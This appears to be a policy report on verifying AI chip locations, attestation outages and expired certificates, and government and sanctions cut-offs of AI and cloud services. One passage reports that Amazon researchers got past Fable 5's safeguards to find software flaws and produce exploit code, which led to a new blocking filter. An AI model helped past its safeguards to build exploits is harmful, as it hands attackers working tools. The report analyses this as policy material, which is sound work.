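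According to NVIDIA's *Usage*, the operator can also switch off attestation, send the agent's traffic through a proxy (an intermediate server), or remove the machine's enrolment with one command. These options are sensible in a tool for finding overheating GPUs, but they make the tool much weaker against an operator who wants to hide something. For example, if the location estimate relies partly on the network address, a proxy in Singapore could make a server elsewhere appear to be in Singapore.

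### From an option to a requirement

In December 2025, NVIDIA announced the software as an "opt-in, customer-installed service" for keeping GPUs running well, with most of the announcement covering power, heat and faults. That month the company also confirmed that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, according to The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). The general release followed in May 2026, and later versions added signed reports.

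On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The stated purpose is to let customers verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 GPUs at the time.

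The requirement came while NVIDIA was under heavy scrutiny over smuggling. Three days later, its chief executive told a Senate committee in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that the company had deployed the tool to help detect and prevent smuggling, but that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

The announcement doesn't cover a hospital in Germany that owns its server, because the hospital is not a neocloud. If the hospital rents the server from a European AI cloud, the cloud company has to run the agent, and NVIDIA receives data about the machine that reads the hospital's scans and about its workload, but not the scans themselves. NVIDIA's *Get detailed node information* lists the processor, disks, network addresses and chassis serial number, among other things. According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, an early version of the service kept its data for 365 days unless the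 operator changed the setting.

### How a response time limits distance

Satellite positioning is a poor way to find a chip in a data centre. The signals often can't get through the walls, and an owner can fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. The main alternative is to time a message. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so the time until the reply arrives sets a maximum distance:

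d ≤ c × t / 2

Here d is the distance between the landmark and the chip, c is the speed of light and t is the round-trip time. The formula divides by two because the signal travels there and back.

Most internet traffic travels through glass fibre, at about two-thirds of the speed of light, and the chip needs some time to answer. If v is the speed in fibre and p is the shortest time in which the chip could answer, the limit becomes:

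d ≤ v × (t − p) / 2

Suppose a GPU is supposed to be in Singapore, and a landmark there receives the GPU's reply 10 milliseconds after sending a request. Light travels about 300 km per millisecond, so the round trip puts the GPU at most 1,500 km away. If the signal travels through fibre at 200 km per millisecond and the GPU takes at least 1 millisecond to answer, the limit is 900 km. The Chinese island of Hainan is just under 2,000 km from Singapore, so the GPU can't be there under either assumption.

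If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the limit in fibre rises to 2,900 km and Hainan is possible again. But the GPU could still be in Singapore, with a busy network or an indirect cable route delaying the reply. A fast reply can confirm that a chip is roughly where it should be, but a slow one is only a reason to look further. A cautious regulator would use the first formula, because the second assumes that the owner has no faster connection, such as a radio link.

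An owner can delay a chip's reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so the chip can look farther from the landmark than it is but not closer. IAPS, a policy institute, therefore considers the method hard to falsify in its early proposal, *Location Verification for AI Chips*. The method is much less precise than GPS, but IAPS thinks it is precise enough to enforce export controls, which mostly depend on which country a chip is in.

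This protection fails if someone extracts the chip's private key, because a cheap computer next to the landmark could then answer for the chip. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes identifying each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware instead of by a key. The prototype re-identified up to 100% of GPUs in small-scale tests, which is promising but is little evidence that the method could tell apart hundreds of thousands of chips.

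Cheating is easier if the landmark times one message and the verifier collects the attestation separately. A server in Singapore could answer the timed message itself and forward the attestation challenge to a GPU in China. TEE.fail demonstrated a similar trick, in which one computer presented the attestation of another computer's GPU as its own. To prevent this, the landmark has to time the signed reply itself, and the chip has to sign it quickly. A reply that took a full second would show only that the chip was within about 100,000 km of fibre, more than twice the Earth's circumference. NVIDIA doesn't explain in its description of the inventory whether Fleet Intelligence ties its timing to a signed reply.

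### What a better check would need

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the available methods by how accurate, secure and repeatable they are, and whether others can verify the results. It concludes that physical inspections and timed messages, which it calls ping-based verification, are the most feasible. It found ping-based checks more robust than other remote location methods, and than inventory tools, video inspections and schemes in which owners mail in their chips. Ping-based checks were also cheaper than physical inspections and easier to extend to more chips.

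CSET recommends using pings to find suspicious cases and sending inspectors to visit them. It estimates that this would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and would help enforcement by generating leads and making smuggling more expensive. But it warns that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSET's conclusion is less optimistic, but the two aren't directly comparable because CSET's system includes inspectors. In fibre, each millisecond of unexplained delay adds roughly 100 km to the chip's possible distance. That matters a good deal if the chip is a short drive from a restricted border, though little if it is in the middle of Texas.

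CSET also wants one organisation to be responsible for recording where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. Without that record, a ping could show that a GPU was in Malaysia but not whether it was meant to be in Japan. BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party could keep the record.

CSET prefers that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Fleet Intelligence doesn't meet this standard, since NVIDIA runs the service, signs the reports and sells the chips. If the service caught a large customer diverting GPUs, NVIDIA could lose that customer's future orders. However, CSET would let companies choose their own methods during a testing period before BIS settled on one, and NVIDIA's requirement could be a reasonable first step under that approach.

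### The dispute over feasibility

US lawmakers have been considering the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on advanced chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the industry's main trade group, whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026. In its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), the association objected to blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warned that they could damage trust in American chips.

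Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist who co-sponsors the bill, gave a different account in November, telling MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said the company could implement the measures. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises the interview, quotes him describing their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." The representatives never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

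This is one side's memory of a private conversation, from someone who wants the bill to pass, so it is weak evidence on its own, but it fits with other evidence. In 2025 independent technical experts told Reuters that the technology to track chips was readily available and that NVIDIA's chips already contained much of it. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that NVIDIA says its GPUs can gather the necessary data. The company also had a location feature running on customers' machines within months of the association's statement.

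The bill's feasibility depends on which kind of check it would require. According to Newsroom America, the draft would accept facility inspections, written assurances from companies or ping-based signals. Companies can provide the first two, and Fleet Intelligence shows that a rough location estimate is possible when the operator cooperates. The association's objection is stronger against a mechanism inside the chip that has to work even when the owner tries to defeat it. Fleet Intelligence hasn't shown that this is possible, because operators can turn it off.

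Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale because it would need vast infrastructure and reliable international cooperation. Software running on 100,000 GPUs weakens the claim about infrastructure. The claim about cooperation is stronger, since an inspector following up a suspicious reply needs permission to enter a building in another country.

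### What happens after a failed check

The service itself reports each machine's status, but its agent can't stop a job or slow a GPU down. Statuses include "Verified", "Degraded" and "Unverified", and NVIDIA's *Inventory* describes alerts that the operator can receive by email or mute for the whole fleet. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* concludes that NVIDIA couldn't use the service to switch off smuggled GPUs even if it found them in China, though the data might help it work out how they got there.

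It isn't known whether a provider that fails a location check, or refuses to install the agent, would lose future deliveries, technical support or software updates. No Fleet Intelligence result is known to have led to any of these losses. NVIDIA has linked the tool to BIS audits and says it will keep visiting customers' sites to check that products are where they should be.

The most plausible form of pressure is control over future supply. In Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026), a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which sells NVIDIA systems in Malaysia, says the company will adopt the tool if promising to do so helps its customers get approval for GPUs. This is a reseller's hope, not NVIDIA's policy, but it suggests that sellers may accept location checks as a condition of getting chips. A neocloud that lost its supply could keep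 running the GPUs it had. The hospital renting from it would notice only later, when the neocloud couldn't replace a broken GPU or add capacity.

NVIDIA holds the serial numbers and estimated locations of enrolled GPUs, so in principle it could also act through attestation, by revoking the certificate of a GPU that appeared to be in the wrong country. There is no public sign that NVIDIA has done this or plans to.

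Revoking a GPU's certificate would also be a poor punishment for smugglers, who could run open-weight models without confidential mode and so wouldn't need the certificate. If a wrong location estimate led NVIDIA to revoke the certificate of the hospital's GPU, the scan-reading model would fail at its next start because it depends on that certificate. Location errors would therefore most harm compliant deployers that use protected models.

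### What 100,000 GPUs can show

The deployment figure is good evidence that the agent works on ordinary servers and that many operators will accept it. It is less impressive as a share of NVIDIA's chips, since the company has hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud service alone. The figure also doesn't show how many of the 100,000 are new enough for attestation, or how often the location estimate is wrong.

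Operators must have enrolled nearly all of these GPUs while the service was optional, and an operator who was smuggling chips had no reason to enrol them. Even if every enrolled GPU were in the right place, that would be almost no evidence of where unenrolled GPUs are. The new requirement should make the sample more useful, provided someone compares the GPUs each provider enrols with the GPUs it bought.

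Epoch AI, a research group, cites Bloomberg reporting which suggests that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported from NVIDIA. Huang told the Senate committee that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that NVIDIA was still investigating. If the reports are right, the GPUs that remained in Malaysia would have passed a location check, and only a count against the import records would have shown that others were missing.

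Investigators also can't easily tell why a GPU has stopped reporting, since a smuggled GPU in a crate and a broken one on a repair bench both send nothing. If 1% of 100,000 GPUs were offline for ordinary reasons at any time, investigators would have 1,000 GPUs to explain, or 125 eight-GPU servers. According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes, operators can set the service to automatically remove machines that have been offline for some time. The removed machines still appear in inventory reports, so an auditor who asked for the full report could find them.

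Location also doesn't show who is using a chip. A GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China, according to Tech Policy Press. It would pass every location check in both cases, so a customer in China could use it without smuggling it.

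## What outages, expired certificates and retired services have stopped

A repair can make a GPU fail attestation even if nobody has moved it, tampered with it or withdrawn its certificate. In an undated advisory, NVIDIA describes this happening to some Hopper GPUs. When diagnostics found a faulty memory channel, the repair permanently switched it off by programming fuses in the chip. The GPU then worked normally and its owner didn't have to return it. But the repair also changed the GPU's measurements, and drivers older than version 550.127.05 didn't recognise the change as legitimate. Attestation therefore failed with a measurement mismatch, as it would after tampering.

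The failure lasted until someone installed a newer driver. Until then, the GPU could still do ordinary work, but a model whose key depended on attestation would not have started. The hospital would also have had to wait for the developer to approve the new driver's reference values. NVIDIA suggests that customers show the advisory to their security teams so that the teams don't mistake the failure for a break-in. The advisory doesn't give the number of GPUs affected or report that any customer lost service.

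The verifier had every response it needed, completed the check and rejected a genuine GPU, so stored certificates and reference values would not have helped.

### Attestation outages in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented outage of attestation itself lasted 201 minutes. Phala, a company that hosts confidential virtual machines, described it in the incident report *2025-08-29 prod6 attestation generation failure* (2025). At 23:43 UTC on 29 August 2025, the Intel program that produces signed quotes on one of Phala's servers stopped working properly. The virtual machines on that server could no longer obtain attestation, and new ones couldn't launch. Phala doesn't report that programs already running there stopped.

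The quote program was sending malformed requests to the cache that holds Intel's certificates, and restarting the program fixed the problem. Intel's own services were not at fault. Phala had no automatic alarm for this failure, so it learned of the problem from a customer 71 minutes after it began. A cache protects a deployer from outages at Intel, but it is also more software for the deployer or its host to monitor.

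Attestation can also require planned downtime. Phala (2026) scheduled six hours of maintenance on 1 April 2026 to update the Intel firmware on one server. It explained that verifiers require an up-to-date status and that servers without one face temporary restrictions.

A much larger outage hit Microsoft's Azure cloud in February 2026. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), a power event in the West US region made services intermittently unavailable from 07:58 UTC on 7 February to 04:24 UTC the next day. *Mitigated* (2026), Microsoft's notice about the same outage, lists Azure's attestation service and two of Azure's key stores among the affected services. But the list has more than 100 entries, including virtual machines and storage, so it is not evidence that attestation was especially fragile.

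A customer whose virtual machines were down in West US had no immediate use for attestation. The outage would have mattered more to a customer whose server was elsewhere but whose verifier or key store was in West US. The outage also shows that one power failure can affect both attestation and key release, so a deployer shouldn't assume that they fail independently.

NVIDIA's public record contains no comparable incident. NVIDIA (2025) lists the remote attestation, RIM and OCSP services separately on its status page. Pingoru's *NVIDIA NGC Outage History* (2026), an outside log of that page, counts 14 incidents from July 2025 to April 2026, totalling almost 71 hours of downtime. None is listed as affecting an attestation service. One disabled NVIDIA's private software registry for 47 minutes, so a server that needed to download its workload image from there might still have failed to start.

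The absence of reported outages says little about how often they happen. If outages occur at random and the status page includes all of them, an observer who has seen none in T years can be 95% confident only that:

average outages per year < 3 / T

The log covers about 0.78 years, so the true rate could still be nearly four a year. NVIDIA decides what to put on the page, and short failures may never appear. Phala's outage is easy to study because Phala published a detailed report, which doesn't mean its service is less reliable. Nobody publishes the number of successful checks, so these cases can't show what share of attestations fail.

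### Endings with a date

On 2 April 2025, Intel permanently closed an older SGX attestation service that used the EPID signature scheme. Intel explains that many products that used the service had passed the end of their servicing lifetime, and that newer products support only the replacement method. Intel had published its *End of Life Announcement* in advance and had limited access to the development version of the service from 29 September 2024.

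After 2 April, relying parties could no longer get fresh results from the old service. The processors kept working. Owners could move to one of Intel's alternatives if their hardware supported it, but those whose processors supported only EPID would probably have had to replace their machines. Neither Intel notice gives the number of users still on the service when it closed.

A deployer can plan for such a date, but only the issuer can change it. Intel postponed the retirement of two old versions of its certificate service from 31 October 2025 to 30 April 2026, as Scott_R_Intel announced on Intel's forum in *Intel PCS API versions 2 and 3*.

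A customer, jun_kimura_dc, asked about a signing certificate that was due to expire on 21 May 2025. Intel replaced it, and the customer's service kept working. The customer then asked which date counts if a signing certificate expires before the data it signed. The thread ends without an answer, which is a problem for anyone writing a strict verifier.

Google missed a similar expiry date in 2025 with its second-generation Chromecast and Chromecast Audio, which play video and sound from other devices. Thomson reported in The Register that an intermediate authority's certificate expired at 16:44 UTC on 9 March, after ten years. Devices that relied on it could no longer connect securely to Google, and users who tried to play something saw an "untrusted device" error. Factory resets didn't help. According to CyberInsider's *Google rolls out fix for bricked Chromecast devices but there's a catch*,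 Google then distributed a fix over several days, but a device had to be online to receive it.

Working hardware failed in many homes at once when the certificate of the authority above it expired. No AI accelerator was involved, but the chain of certificates has the same structure as a GPU's, with one authority above many devices. NVIDIA is unlikely to repeat this mistake soon, since its GPU certificates seem to have no practical expiry date.

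### When the replacement is riskier than the expiry

The expiry of Microsoft's 2011 Secure Boot certificates affected far more machines and stopped almost none. Google Cloud gives the dates for three of them:

| Certificate's purpose | Expired in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Authorising changes to the lists of allowed and banned software | 24 June |
| Signing other companies' bootloaders, including Linux's | 27 June |
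| Signing the Windows bootloader | 19 October |

Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) predicted that computers without the 2023 replacement certificates would still start normally and receive ordinary Windows updates, missing only new protections for the start-up process. Maldonado's *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* (2026) reported five days after the last expiry that such computers were still starting. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about the Secure Boot update process* (2025) explains that an expired certificate can no longer sign new components. The firmware still accepts the bootloader that the certificate signed before it expired.

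However, installing the new certificates can lock a machine. The change alters a measurement of the Secure Boot settings, and many systems seal their disk encryption key to that measurement. Google Cloud warns that an affected virtual machine will stop during start-up and ask for a recovery key. According to Windows Report's *Windows 11 KB5083769 & KB5082052 Incorrectly Trigger BitLocker Recovery Prompts*, some company-managed PCs with certain settings also asked for a recovery key in April 2026, at the first restart after an update moved them to the newly signed bootloader.

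Confidential computing makes old certificates harder to replace. According to Microsoft's *Secure Boot certificate updates for Linux on Azure virtual machines* (2026), confidential virtual machines created before April 2024 still start with the old certificates. If an administrator updates the certificates by hand without resealing the disk key, the machine goes into recovery mode. Microsoft recommends recreating these machines instead, and says there are very few of them.

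Customers can't always install the new certificates themselves. On some other Azure virtual machines, the update failed because it depended on coordination with Microsoft's host platform. Microsoft's *Known issues and resolutions for Secure Boot certificates updates* (2026) told those customers to wait for a future fix.

As with the Hopper repair, a legitimate change meant that a healthy machine no longer matched what the check was set to accept. A company can plan for this on its own computers by storing the recovery keys, but a hospital has no recovery key for a developer's encrypted weights.

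The Microsoft certificates that computers use to confirm they are talking to genuine Windows Update servers expire on 17 May and 19 June 2027. Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* (2026) warns that some Windows versions need action from IT staff to stay connected. These certificates may behave differently from Secure Boot's, because a connection needs a valid certificate each time, while Secure Boot can go on accepting an old signature.

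### Stopping or continuing without an answer

Apple intended Macs to open apps even when they couldn't check the developer's certificate, but many failed to. Macs use Apple's OCSP server to check whether Apple has revoked a certificate. On 12 November 2020, the day Apple released macOS Big Sur, this server slowed down. Lawler (2020) reported in *Apple’s Gatekeeper Issues Might Have Slowed Down Your Mac Earlier* that third-party apps took minutes to open or didn't open at all.

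Lawler reported that the problems lasted about half an hour. AppleInsider's *Apple server issue caused app install, macOS update failures, runtime problems* reported a few hours, and The Eclectic Light Company's *Is Apple keeping its promises over online OCSP certificate checks?* (2021) reported several hours. Some users may have had trouble for longer than others.

Daring Fireball (2020) explains that macOS skipped the check if there was no network connection, but apparently had no provision for a reachable server that didn't respond. SentinelOne's *What Happened to My Mac?* describes the checking process as waiting for an answer instead of giving up. Offline Macs could therefore open apps while connected ones hung. A developer quoted in *Apple Server Outage Makes Mac Apps Hang on Launch* (2020) found that blocking the connection to Apple's server solved the problem. Other users had to wait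 until the server recovered.

Afterwards, Apple updated its support document to explain the checks. Symmetrical Data Security's *Apple Responds to macOS Privacy Concerns* (2020) quotes the company as saying it had never combined data from these checks with information about users or their devices.

Engineers say that a system fails closed if it stops when it can't complete a check, and fails open if it continues. One product can do both:

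| System | Problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| macOS in 2020 | No network connection | The app opens |
| macOS in 2020 | Apple's server doesn't respond | The app hangs |
| Secure Boot | The signing certificate has expired | The computer starts |
| Secure Boot | The firmware doesn't trust the signing certificate | The computer doesn't start |
| Chromecast | An authority's certificate has expired | The device can't connect |
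| Intel's combined CPU and GPU check | NVIDIA's service doesn't respond | Intel issues no result |

The stops in this table all affect something that is starting, connecting or asking for a new result. None of the incident reports describes a running AI job that ended because an attestation response failed to arrive. Only the Hopper advisory clearly concerns attestation of AI accelerators. Phala's report doesn't mention GPUs, and the Apple, Chromecast and Secure Boot cases have only the mechanism in common with AI accelerator attestation.

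Security designers prefer to fail closed because an attacker can block the answer to a query. Someone who has stolen a GPU's key and controls the server's network could block every query about the key's certificate. If the verifier accepted the certificate whenever it got no answer, revoking the certificate would not stop that person.

Relying on outdated revocation data carries a similar risk. According to The Eclectic Light Company's *Checks on executable code in Catalina and Big Sur* (2020), earlier versions of macOS used a local list that Apple updated only periodically, so a Mac could accept a revoked signature for a couple of weeks after someone discovered the problem. Online checks removed most of that delay, but they also made the 2020 outage possible.

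In November 2025, Intel updated its revocation lists to block forged attestations from the TEE.fail researchers' automated program, but it didn't announce a revocation covering whole processor families. Intel warned that a sample verification tool supplied with the program used a stored copy of the old list and would still accept the forgeries.

Operators see many more ordinary faults than attacks, so they often want the system to continue. The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2020) made the case after Apple's outage that essential services should be fail-safe. The choice can be written as a comparison of expected costs. Continuing is cheaper if:

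q × L < C

Here q is the chance that a machine is compromised when its answer is missing, L is the loss from trusting a compromised machine, and C is the cost of stopping. If stopping would cost the hospital €50,000 and trusting a compromised server would cost it €5 million, the hospital should continue when q is below 1%.

If a stolen model would cost the developer €500 million and an outage only a €5,000 refund, the developer should continue only if q is below 0.001%. The hospital and the developer can agree on the risk of an attack and still want opposite policies, because an outage mostly harms the hospital and a theft mostly harms the developer. Under NVIDIA's reference architecture, the developer's side controls the policy for releasing the key, so the system will usually stop.

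As a compromise, a verifier could reject a revoked certificate immediately but rely on the last good answer for a fixed period when the issuer doesn't respond. It would also need a short time limit for each query. Apple's experience suggests testing the verifier with a server that doesn't reply as well as with the network disconnected. Intel recommends that applications retry when NVIDIA's service is slow.

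None of this would have helped the owner of a repaired Hopper GPU, because the GPU's check ran to completion and failed. Until the owner could install a newer driver, someone with authority over the policy would have had to read NVIDIA's advisory and grant an exception.

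## What governments and sanctions have stopped

Phala ended its attestation outage by restarting a program, but a technical fix cannot end a cut-off ordered by a government. Service returns only if the government relents, a court intervenes or the supplier decides it has cut off more than the law requires. The largest known cut-off of an AI system took place in June 2026.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

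Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a US government order at 5:21 pm Eastern Time that Friday to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees.

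Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including US citizens. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Spencer Fane, says that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply and that the government gave the company's business customers no notice.

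Anthropic said it had deployed the recalled model to hundreds of millions of people. Its other models stayed available, which helped customers whose software could switch to an older one. A hospital that had tested and approved only Fable 5 could hardly have made that switch over a weekend.

The legal instrument was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. According to Just Security, the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

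Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited two legal grounds in the letter. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, finds no precedent for using these grounds against foreigners of every nationality.

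Lawyers also doubt that using a model over the internet is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department itself said in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Rozenshtein finds the order more plausible, because some answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed for cyberattack tools. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order set aside, but negotiation ended the controls a week later.

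The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. Anthropic later found that every model it tested, including several older and weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

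Those were Anthropic's own tests, and the government may have had evidence it didn't publish. Still, many outside cybersecurity executives agreed with the company and signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Spencer Fane gives the number of signatories as more than 80, and the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* gives it as more than 100.

### How access came back

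Access returned in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, but only for a few approved organisations. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 on its own services the next day. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer.

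In return, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. It also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The filter wrongly flagged harmless coding requests more often than before, so the restored service was slightly different from the one customers had lost. A deployer that has to validate its AI system before using it might need to repeat some of that work after such a restoration.

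In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the outcome of the standoff a fragile truce. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing it and offered no hearing or appeal.

OpenAI held back a model without receiving such an order. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that the White House asked the company to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI released it to a small group of partners on 26 June, and the administration cleared a wider launch on 8 July. No deployed system stopped, but customers who had planned on the new model waited at least 12 days. Sacks, who had defended the action against Anthropic, warned that restricting access to leading models could undermine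 the country's AI strategy.

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the action against Anthropic served as an implicit threat to every other developer. That is an inference from the timing, but a reasonable one, since OpenAI agreed to the request two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. The government has since completed a "voluntary framework" for advanced models but has not published it. According to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*, outsiders don't know, among other things, which models it covers or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

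After the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk on 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately. Tillipman (2026) notes that the military reportedly kept using Claude in operations in Iran, so even a government's order to its own staff doesn't prove that a system stopped.

### Cut-offs through sanctions

Sanctions usually leave more decisions to the supplier. When a government puts a person or company on a sanctions list, everyone under its law has to stop most dealings with them. The listing doesn't specify which mailbox Microsoft must close or when, so Microsoft's lawyers have to decide.

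Amsterdam Trade Bank was a solvent Dutch bank with about 23,000 private account holders. Russia's Alfa Bank owned 78% of it. The United States put the Dutch bank itself on its sanctions list on 6 April 2022, according to Wessels (2023), in *Russia sanctions impacting insolvencies*. VBK's *Het recht van de curator op ongehinderde toegang tot digitale administratie* reports that Microsoft took the bank's IT systems offline eight days before the bank went bankrupt on 22 April. According to the Dutch IT magazine Computable, the bankruptcy trustees argued that Microsoft could have waited until a month after the listing, which would have been about three weeks later.

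The bank lost its ability to make payments as well as its email. GTR's *Solvent but bankrupt* reports that Amazon gave notice it would withdraw cloud storage, and that another technology company cut the bank's connection to SEPA, the European payment system. Deutsche Bank, ING and UBS blocked its accounts. Unable to make payments, the bank would probably have failed even with working email, so the case is weak evidence that closing a cloud account alone can destroy a bank. DNB's *Payout Dutch Deposit Guarantee Amsterdam Trade Bank, 2022* (2024) puts the payout to depositors in the first month at €641 million, or 95% of guaranteed deposits.

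The trustees also could not access the bank's records. On 3 May, a judge in Amsterdam ordered Microsoft's Irish subsidiary to give them access or pay penalties of €10 million a day, up to €100 million. The judge did not find it plausible that this would breach US or European sanctions. European law could therefore override an American supplier's refusal, but the bank had already failed by the time the order came, 19 days after the cut-off.

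The facts are less clear for Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. Trump imposed sanctions on Khan by executive order on 6 February 2025. In May, the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider (Quell, 2025, *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*).

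Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had ended or suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Techzine adds that Microsoft stayed in contact with the court while "disconnecting" Khan's account, so that other services could continue. These reports can both be true if only Khan lost his account, but they don't establish who decided to disconnect it. The court may have given up his mailbox mainly because it feared a wider cut-off. The United States later sanctioned eight of the court's judges and both deputy prosecutors, JusticeInfo reports.

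Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, recovered faster. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, and Microsoft suspended the refiner's email and other services four days later. Nayara complained that it had received no notice and had paid for the services in full. It went to the Delhi High Court on 28 July, and Microsoft restored the services about two days later, before the court had ruled. Neither India nor the United States had sanctioned Nayara, so an American supplier had cut off an Indian customer because of European law. A deployer who checks only the law of the supplier's home country could miss this risk.

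After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western certificate companies revoked the web certificates of some sanctioned Russian banks, including VTB, or stopped issuing them new ones. Browsers use these certificates to confirm that a website belongs to the bank. The banks' servers kept running, but customers could see a security warning when they tried to open the site. Russia's digital ministry set up its own certificate authority in March 2022. The main Western browsers don't trust it by default, so customers had to use a Russian browser or install the authority's root certificate themselves.

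| Case | Authority | Legal basis | Company that acted | Layer stopped | Notice | Duration and restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian banks, 2022 | US, EU and other governments | Sanctions | Western certificate companies | Web certificate | Varied | Lasting for some banks, which changed issuer |
| Amsterdam Trade Bank, 2022 | US and UK | Sanctions | Microsoft, with Amazon giving notice | Account | US listing eight days earlier | Bank never recovered; trustees won access after 19 days |
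| Court prosecutor, 2025 | US president | Sanctions by executive order | Microsoft, though who decided is disputed | One email account | Sanctions some weeks earlier | No known restoration; prosecutor changed provider |
| Nayara Energy, 2025 | EU | Sanctions | Microsoft | Account | None, according to Nayara | About eight days; Microsoft restored it during a lawsuit |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | US Commerce Department | Export control letter | Anthropic | Access to the models | About 90 minutes | Controls lifted after 18 days; public access back the next day |
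| GPT-5.6, 2026 | White House | Request, with no order | OpenAI | General release | Before launch | Wider launch cleared after 12 days |

### Whether attestation is next

No documented government cut-off has used AI accelerator attestation. In most cases, a supplier closed an account or withdrew a service. Russian banks did lose certificates, but these were for websites rather than chips.

Some people think these cases prove that governments will use attestation in the same way. Their best evidence is the June letter, which shows that a government will stop a widely used AI model within hours, on a legal theory many lawyers doubt, and that the supplier will comply first and argue afterwards. The Commerce Department already sends the same kind of letter to companies in the chip trade, and NVIDIA has the certificates, reference values and customer records it would need to carry out an order.

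The Russian certificates offer some technical precedent, because certificate companies stopped vouching for particular customers, as NVIDIA would if it revoked a GPU's certificate. But a bank can buy a web certificate from any issuer that browsers trust, or persuade its customers to trust a new one. A hospital whose model developer accepts only NVIDIA's root certificate has no other issuer to use, so a refusal by NVIDIA would be harder to work around.

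This shows that a government could order a supplier to use attestation and that the supplier would probably obey, but not that a government would choose this method. Revoking a chip's certificate normally has no effect until the next check, so a government in a hurry would usually get faster results from the company that runs the service.

Others conclude from the same cases that governments don't need attestation at all, because accounts and contracts are enough. This is true for models that run on the developer's servers. According to Tech Policy Press, the weights of models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic typically stay in the United States, and only access crosses the border. Anthropic could therefore switch off Fable 5 worldwide without accessing customers' machines or checking any chips.

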